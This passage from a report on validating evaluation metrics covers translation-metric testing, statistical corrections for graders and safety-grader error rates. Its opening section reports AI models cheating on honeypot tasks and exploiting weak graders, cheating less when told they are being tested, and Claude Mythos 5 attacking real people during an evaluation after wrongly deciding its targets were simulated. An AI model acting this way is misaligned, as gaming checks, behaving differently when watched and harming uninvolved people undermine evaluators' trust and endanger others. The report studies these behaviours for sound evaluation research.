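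peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, made a small comparison with a cue. It used a honeypot, a task with a deliberately planted opportunity to cheat, and added one line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
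| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line barely affected the older model but reduced the newer one's cheating by about four-fifths. The comparison covers a single honeypot, and peralice calls the work very tentative. The added line may also have hinted that cheating was unwelcome. A third version of the prompt, with an equally plain hint but no mention of a benchmark, would help separate the two effects. But Fable 5.2 may already have suspected a test in some runs without the line, in which case the comparison understates the effect.

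Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of runs across peralice's whole set of honeypots, a third of the rate for Claude Opus 5.5. But it did cheat on an ordinary coding task with a flawed scoring system, and peralice had the impression that it exploited weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5. If so, its low cheating rate on the honeypots does not represent its behaviour elsewhere.

Other evidence is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes experiments by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who inserted thoughts about being tested into the reasoning of openly available models and found little effect on benchmark behaviour. It also cites a 2025 study in which such reasoning reduced covert misbehaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak link between detecting a test and behaving differently, but examined behaviour in depth in just one model.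 Models can also recognise a test without saying so in their output. Li and colleagues cite several studies that changed safety-related behaviour by altering the internal signals associated with test awareness, a method that does not depend on what the model writes.

A model that believes it is being tested can behave worse as well as better. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people uninvolved in the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran simulated versions of the incident and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of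 a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of the evaluation. We would expect a lower failure rate in either case. If awareness were the cause, the newer models' advantage should shrink on versions of the task that look less like a test to them.

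## How to validate a metric while systems keep improving

A metric that agrees with human raters on this year's systems may disagree with them on next year's, so researchers have to keep testing it. The failures in translation, summarisation and safety testing point to a procedure with five steps:

1. Have people rate the output of current systems every year, including new types of system. Nobody could tell from ROUGE's record on earlier summarisers that it would rank GPT-3's summaries, which readers liked best, below those of weaker systems.
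2. Use qualified raters who have to mark specific errors. In 2020, WMT's less expert raters put a good human paraphrase below every machine translation.
3. Collect a second, independent set of ratings, and report how well the two sets agree next to the metric's own agreement. Without this ceiling, nobody can tell a poor metric from noisy raters.
4. Report results separately for each band of quality and each type of system. One very bad system can produce a high overall correlation, and a bias against one type of system goes unnoticed when few systems of that type take part.
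5. Keep the metric out of training and out of the selection of outputs. Otherwise its score can rise without a matching gain in quality.

WMT comes closest to following this procedure, and its results change from year to year. In 2025, small open models such as Llama 3.1 8B were poor judges of translation systems. The report on the 2026 round, which *Hy-MT3* cites, describes compact open models in its subtitle as "competitive quality evaluators".

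Comparing metrics with human performance matters most when tasks differ in difficulty. In 2025, Lavie and colleagues tested how closely metrics matched a human annotator in marking the faulty characters in each translation. The best metric reached an F1 of 35% for English–Maasai and 9% for English–Chinese, while a second human annotator reached 93% and 12%, respectively. The metrics were therefore much closer to human performance on Chinese, even though they scored lower there.

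To reduce the rating work, WMT also had people rate only the half of the source texts that the systems had translated most differently. Each rating therefore gives more information about how the systems differ, but the rated texts don't represent the whole test set.

### Sentinel metrics

Choosing a suitable agreement measure helps guard against misleading results. WMT stopped using Pearson's correlation because of outliers and now uses soft pairwise accuracy (SPA). On the 2025 data, SPA separated the metrics into 20 statistically distinct groups, compared with 10 for ordinary pairwise accuracy. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) caution that SPA is a heuristic, because the p-values it compares do not measure the size of a difference.

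Measuring how closely a metric agrees with people doesn't show why it agrees. To investigate this, WMT includes sentinel metrics, which are learned metrics that lack information needed to judge a translation properly. One receives only the source text, and another only the translation. If either does well, the evaluation is rewarding something other than accurate translation.

| Metric | Input | System level (SPA) | Segment level |
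|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-src | Source | 0.509 | 0.193 |
| Sentinel-cand | Translation | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| CometKiwi | Source and translation | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| COMET-22 | Source, translation and reference | 0.709 | 0.539 |

The source-only metric gives every translation of a text the same score, so it cannot distinguish between systems. It can still predict which texts are hard to translate. If WMT had pooled segments from different sources, this ability alone could have produced a respectable correlation. But WMT compares only translations of the same source, and the metric came second to last on single segments.

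The translation-only metric ranked low overall, as the organisers had hoped, but it beat CometKiwi at both levels. CometKiwi's agreement with the raters in 2025 is therefore no evidence that it measures whether a translation matches its source. The translation-only metric also ranked systems slightly better than MetricX-25 on the two language pairs without references, with an SPA of 0.593 against 0.583.

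When Lavie and colleagues removed the translation systems that developers had probably tuned to metrics, the translation-only metric gained 0.112, more than any other metric. A plausible reason is that tuning had led those systems to produce text that scores well on learned metrics regardless of the source text.

LLM judges need the same kind of control, such as the simple program Chen and colleagues used to reproduce human labels from surface features. The control should receive exactly what the judge receives. The same label sets looked sound when the program scored answers one at a time, and the problem appeared only when it received both answers in a pair, as the judge did.

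### Challenge sets

A challenge set is a collection of texts built around a known type of error. It can expose a weakness that rarely shows up in an ordinary test set. WMT's 2025 evaluation included four, from different research teams:

- CoDrift contains translations that start faithfully and then drift into fluent but irrelevant text. CometKiwi and MetricX often gave them high scores.
- GAMBIT+ contains pairs of translations that differ only in the gender of a person with a given occupation, where the source leaves the gender open. All the metrics tested scored the two versions differently. The average gap was under 4% for some metrics and over 100% for one.
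- SSA-MTE contains human-rated translations for 11 language pairs involving African languages. Most metrics had a Spearman correlation below 0.4 with the raters, and for Portuguese–Emakhuwa it was about 0.1. MetricX-25, one of the best metrics on this set, did no better than chrF.
- MSLC25 contains very poor translations and odd cases such as empty texts.

*MSLC25* (Knowles, Larkin and Lo, 2025) tested metrics on six Japanese–Chinese translation systems saved at early points in their training. The worst system produced unreadable nonsense, yet the UvA-MT metric rated this output about as highly as that of the systems in WMT's competition. CometKiwi and MetricX-25 also had trouble ranking the worst systems. WMT's usual test would not reveal these failures because its entrants are mostly good. A developer who uses such a metric as a training reward could reinforce nonsense early in training.

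Challenge sets don't show how often an error occurs in real output, so a metric that fails such a set may still rank current systems well. They also cover only errors that somebody has thought of, and better systems tend to make new kinds of errors.

### How large a difference in score has to be

Lavie and colleagues estimated whether people would notice a given gain in metric score, such as one BLEU point, using pairs of systems from the 14 language pairs that had references. For each pair of systems, they tested whether the difference in human ratings was statistically significant. They then fitted a curve, constrained never to fall, that gives the probability of a significant difference in human ratings for each difference in metric score. A second curve gives the probability that the difference in metric scores is itself significant. The table shows where each curve reaches 80%.

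| Metric | Significant in the metric's scores | Significant in human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.87 | 3.0 |
| chrF | 0.66 | 2.8 |
| COMET-22 (0–1 scale) | 0.0041 | 0.017 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.64 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | 1.5 | 6.1 |

A lead of one BLEU point would usually pass a significance test, which shows only that the same system would probably get a higher BLEU score on another sample of similar texts. Human raters are likely to see a clear difference only when the lead is about three points or more. The 0.5-point lead that many researchers treat as meaningful is too small by either standard.

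These thresholds describe the mix of systems and languages in 2025. They would change if the competing systems were closer in quality, or if there were more human ratings, which make smaller differences significant. They do not protect against system-dependent bias. Lavie and colleagues say the thresholds do not replace significance tests or human evaluation.

### Combining many metric scores with a few human ratings

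Developers usually choose between human ratings, which are accurate but few, and metric scores, which are plentiful but biased. They can also combine the two. Over any set of texts,

mean human score = mean metric score + mean of (human score − metric score)

The metric's mean is easy to compute for thousands of texts. Estimating the mean gap between human and metric scores requires human ratings, but only for a random sample of the texts.

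Suppose a system has translated 10,000 texts and people have rated 100 of them, chosen at random. On those 100, the human ratings average 74 and the metric's scores average 80, which is 6 points higher. On the other 9,900, the metric's scores average 82. Subtracting the 6 points gives a combined estimate of 76 for the system's quality. The human ratings alone would give 74. The combined estimate is 2 points higher because the metric's scores indicate that the system did slightly worse on the sampled texts than on the rest.

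The estimate is right on average, however biased the metric is, because the gap includes that bias. If the metric overrates this system by 6 points, the correction removes those 6 points. But developers have to measure the gap separately for each system, because applying one system's gap to another would reintroduce system-dependent bias.

The correction does not always make the estimate more precise. A very noisy metric can make it worse than the human ratings alone, so statisticians give the metric a weight, λ:

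estimate = human mean on rated texts + λ × (metric mean on other texts − metric mean on rated texts)

With λ = 1 this is the estimate above, since 74 + (82 − 80) is 76. With λ = 0 it ignores the metric. Let σₕ and σₘ be the standard deviations of the human and metric scores across texts, r their correlation and n the number of rated texts. If metric scores are plentiful, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the rated texts:

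variance = (σₕ² − 2λrσₕσₘ + λ²σₘ²) / n

This is smallest when λ = rσₕ/σₘ, which gives

variance = σₕ²(1 − r²) / n

The mean of n human ratings has a variance of σₕ²/n, where σₕ² is the variance of a single rating. Using the metric as a control variate multiplies this variance by 1 − r², where r is the metric's correlation with the ratings. A developer who would otherwise need 1,000 ratings therefore needs 1,000 × (1 − r²).

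| Correlation between metric and human scores | Ratings needed instead of 1,000 | Value of each rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 910 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 750 | 1.3 |
| 0.7 | 510 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 190 | 5.3 |

The relevant correlation, r, is between human and metric scores across the texts of a single system. To compare two systems, one takes the difference between their scores on each text, and r is then the correlation between the human differences and the metric differences.

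Gao and colleagues tested the method on six WMT datasets from 2022 to 2024. They repeatedly drew 20 to 200 texts with human ratings and 800 without, and checked the results against the full set of ratings. The 95% confidence intervals based only on scores from GEMBA, a metric that prompts a language model, contained the true difference between two systems about 30% of the time. Intervals that combined metric scores with human ratings contained it close to 95% of the time, and were narrower than intervals from the human ratings alone. Even adding BLEU scores narrowed the intervals, though much less than adding MetricX scores did. With few ratings, the standard significance test could give too many false positives. A permutation test, which shuffles the data instead of assuming a normal distribution, was more reliable.

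A metric can thus be useful without being accurate enough to replace people. Gao and colleagues propose measuring this usefulness with the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio (PPSR). For each pair of systems, they square the correlation between the differences in human scores and the differences in metric scores, then average the results over all pairs. A PPSR of 0.4 means that using the metric reduces the number of human ratings needed by about 40%. On Japanese–English data from 2023, PPSR showed a significant difference between the metrics in 500 of 595 pairs, compared with 338 for SPA.

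PPSR ranks metrics quite differently from SPA, and more like segment-level measures. This is expected because the method uses the metric to predict differences on single texts and relies on human ratings for the average. A metric that is erratic on single texts but accurate on average may save few human ratings. PPSR also doesn't measure whether a metric is valid on its own. Because it squares the correlation, a metric that consistently ranks good translations below bad ones can still score well.

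### Correcting a safety grader

The same estimate works for the share of a model's outputs that are harmful, if each harmful output is scored 1 and each harmless one 0. The grader from the arithmetic of rare failures catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, so if 1% of outputs are harmful, it flags about 5.9%. If people label 1,000 randomly chosen outputs and find 10 harmful, while the grader flags 59 of the same 1,000, the human rate minus the grader's rate is −4.9 percentage points. Adding this difference to the grader's overall rate of 5.9% gives an estimate of 1.0%.

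The estimate is no longer biased, but the grader has added little precision. The human labels alone give a standard error of 0.31 percentage points. Giving the grader full weight raises this to 0.69 points because its many false alarms add noise. The best weight, about 0.15, reduces the standard error only to 0.29 points. The next table applies the formula for r² to the same grader at different rates of harm.

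| Outputs that are harmful | Correlation between grader and people | Human labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.85 | 72% |
| 5% | 0.64 | 41% |
| 1% | 0.36 | 13% |

As a model becomes safer, the same grader saves fewer labels. Developers can get a more precise estimate by choosing which outputs people label. If people label 500 flagged and 500 unflagged outputs, and the developer weights each group by its actual share of all outputs, the standard error falls to about 0.17 points. However, only about one unflagged output in 1,000 is harmful, so the estimate depends heavily on whether the sample includes one.

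Another correction uses the grader's known error rates directly:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a grader flags 5.85% of outputs as harmful, and it catches 90% of harmful outputs but also flags 5% of harmless ones. The estimated share of harmful outputs is then (5.85 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 1.0%. If the false-alarm rate on a new model is 5.5% instead of 5%, the same measured rate implies that only 0.4% of outputs are harmful. It is therefore too risky to reuse error rates measured on an older model. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a judge's hit and false-alarm rates in the estimate and lets them differ between groups of outputs.

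### Why a judge no better than the model saves little

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no way of correcting the judge with human labels can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half.

An example shows where the half comes from. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the judge grades 90 of the 100 answers correctly, so each makes ten errors. At best, the judge flags all ten wrong answers and its own errors are all false alarms, so half of its 20 flags are right. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth is then 0.44, which means a saving of 44%. If the judge instead misses five wrong answers and raises five false alarms, the saving is only 20%.

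In general, if a share x of the model's answers are wrong and the judge makes equally many errors, the best possible squared correlation is

r² = (1 − 2x) / (2(1 − x))

This approaches one half as x approaches zero but never reaches it. The safety grader, for example, is right about 95% of the time, so when 99% of the model's outputs are harmless, the grader makes mistakes more often than the model produces harmful outputs.

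The limit applies to new models that may be better than any available judge, which are the models developers most want to evaluate with fewer labels. One way around it is to give the judge information that the model lacked.

### The Last Translation Benchmark

In September 2026, Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues released the Last Translation Benchmark, a collection of 3,456 hard inputs in 109 languages. Each input comes with a human translation and an average of 1.8 rules that describe the mistakes to look for. One input is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The usual Czech word for a nurse is feminine, and the models shown in the paper used it even though nurses who hold a men's record must be men. The rule for this input is to reject that word, which a judge can do even if it would have made the same mistake itself.

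The 260 contributors wrote the inputs and rules. The benchmark's website translated each input with up to ten models, and a language model checked the results against the rules. A contributor could submit an input only if at least eight of ten machine translations broke at least one rule and the human translation broke none. A second contributor fluent in the languages then reviewed it for fairness.

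To test the rules, 22 annotators rated translations of 317 inputs in 19 language pairs, first without the rules and then with them. The table compares their scores with those of the language model Gemma 4, which served as both a rule checker and an ordinary judge. Its figures come from a larger set of 911 inputs.

| Translation by | Passed all rules | Ordinary judge's score | Human score without rules | Human score with rules |
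|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human contributor | 99% | 78 | 81 | 91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44% | 83 | 77 | 68 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 15% | 83 | 64 | 52 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 7% | 77 | 53 | 40 |
| Google Translate | 3% | 62 | 39 | 28 |

When Gemma 4 judged translations without the rules, it ranked two machine translators above the human translator and put GPT-5.4 Mini almost level with the human. When it checked translations against the rules, it ranked the translators in the same order as the annotators did. Across six language models, the average Kendall correlation with the annotators' ranking was 0.91 with the rules and 0.35 without them. With the rules, the models also agreed more with each other (0.87, compared with 0.72), and most of them favoured their own translations less.

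The correlation of 0.91 is based on only seven translators, and the rule checkers ranked one pair of them in the opposite order from the annotators. One of the seven was the human contributor, whose translations had to pass the rules for the input to be accepted. But the annotators' ranking was equally close to the rule checkers' before the annotators had seen the rules, so the agreement was not simply a result of seeing them.

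Another experiment supports the idea that the rules supply missing information. Translation models' average pass rate rose from 7% to 90% when they received the rules in advance, but reached only 13% when they wrote their own rules first. The models could follow the rules they were given but could not predict the errors themselves.

Zouhar and colleagues call the benchmark a stress test, and its inputs do not represent ordinary use. Contributors looked for sentences that current models get wrong, including puns, slang and sentences without vowels, so a model that fails most of them may still translate everyday text well. The selection may also be unfair to the models on the website, because contributors kept inputs that most of those models had failed. The other 19 of the 29 models tested were not used in the selection. Developers could also train models to satisfy the rules, which Zouhar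 and colleagues ask them to avoid except in controlled studies.

### LLM judges and safety metrics

Most of these practices carry over to other metrics. IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track* evaluates metrics for spoken translation much as WMT does, using SPA for whole systems and Kendall's tau for single segments. Chatbot developers can keep their evaluation judge out of training, test it on edits that should change its verdict and edits that shouldn't, and have people label a random sample of each new model's answers. Safety testing needs a separate sample for each model and each attack, because a grader's errors can differ between them. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the labelled outputs have to come from real use or from tests that the model cannot distinguish from real use.

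The procedure is harder to sustain outside translation, partly because experts are scarce. *EuroExec* (2026), which used human experts to evaluate models on executive decisions, points out that once the experts' time is used up, adding a newer model means repeating the whole study. A different group of experts would also give different scores.

Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026), in *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, tried to validate metrics without human labels. They had a language model damage reference texts to six degrees, from a harmless paraphrase to severe fabrication. A good metric should score the texts lower as the damage gets worse. They then compared how this test and human ratings ranked the metrics. For question answering in Czech and Slovak, the two rankings correlated at up to 0.96. The correlation was between about 0.27 and 0.54 for most translation pairs, and between 0.04 and 0.83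 for summaries, depending on which model did the damage. It was high for Czech–Ukrainian translation partly because the standard ROUGE software discards Cyrillic letters, which made several metrics obviously bad. Damaged references can identify poor metrics without human ratings, but they are a weak substitute for ratings of strong systems, whose differences are much subtler than the damage.

Safety metrics have the additional problem that there is no agreed scale of harm. WMT's annotators share definitions of minor and major translation errors, whereas the jailbreak graders HarmBench and StrongREJECT define a successful jailbreak differently. A grader validated against one set of labels may disagree with the other set without being wrong, and researchers cannot pool the two sets to get a larger sample.

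Translation also has an institution that pays for new ratings every year and publishes them with the systems' outputs. Most validation studies of safety graders, by contrast, are one-off projects, so their error rates describe the models available when the researchers collected the labels. A developer who wants a grader's false-alarm rate on a model released this month usually has to commission new labels.
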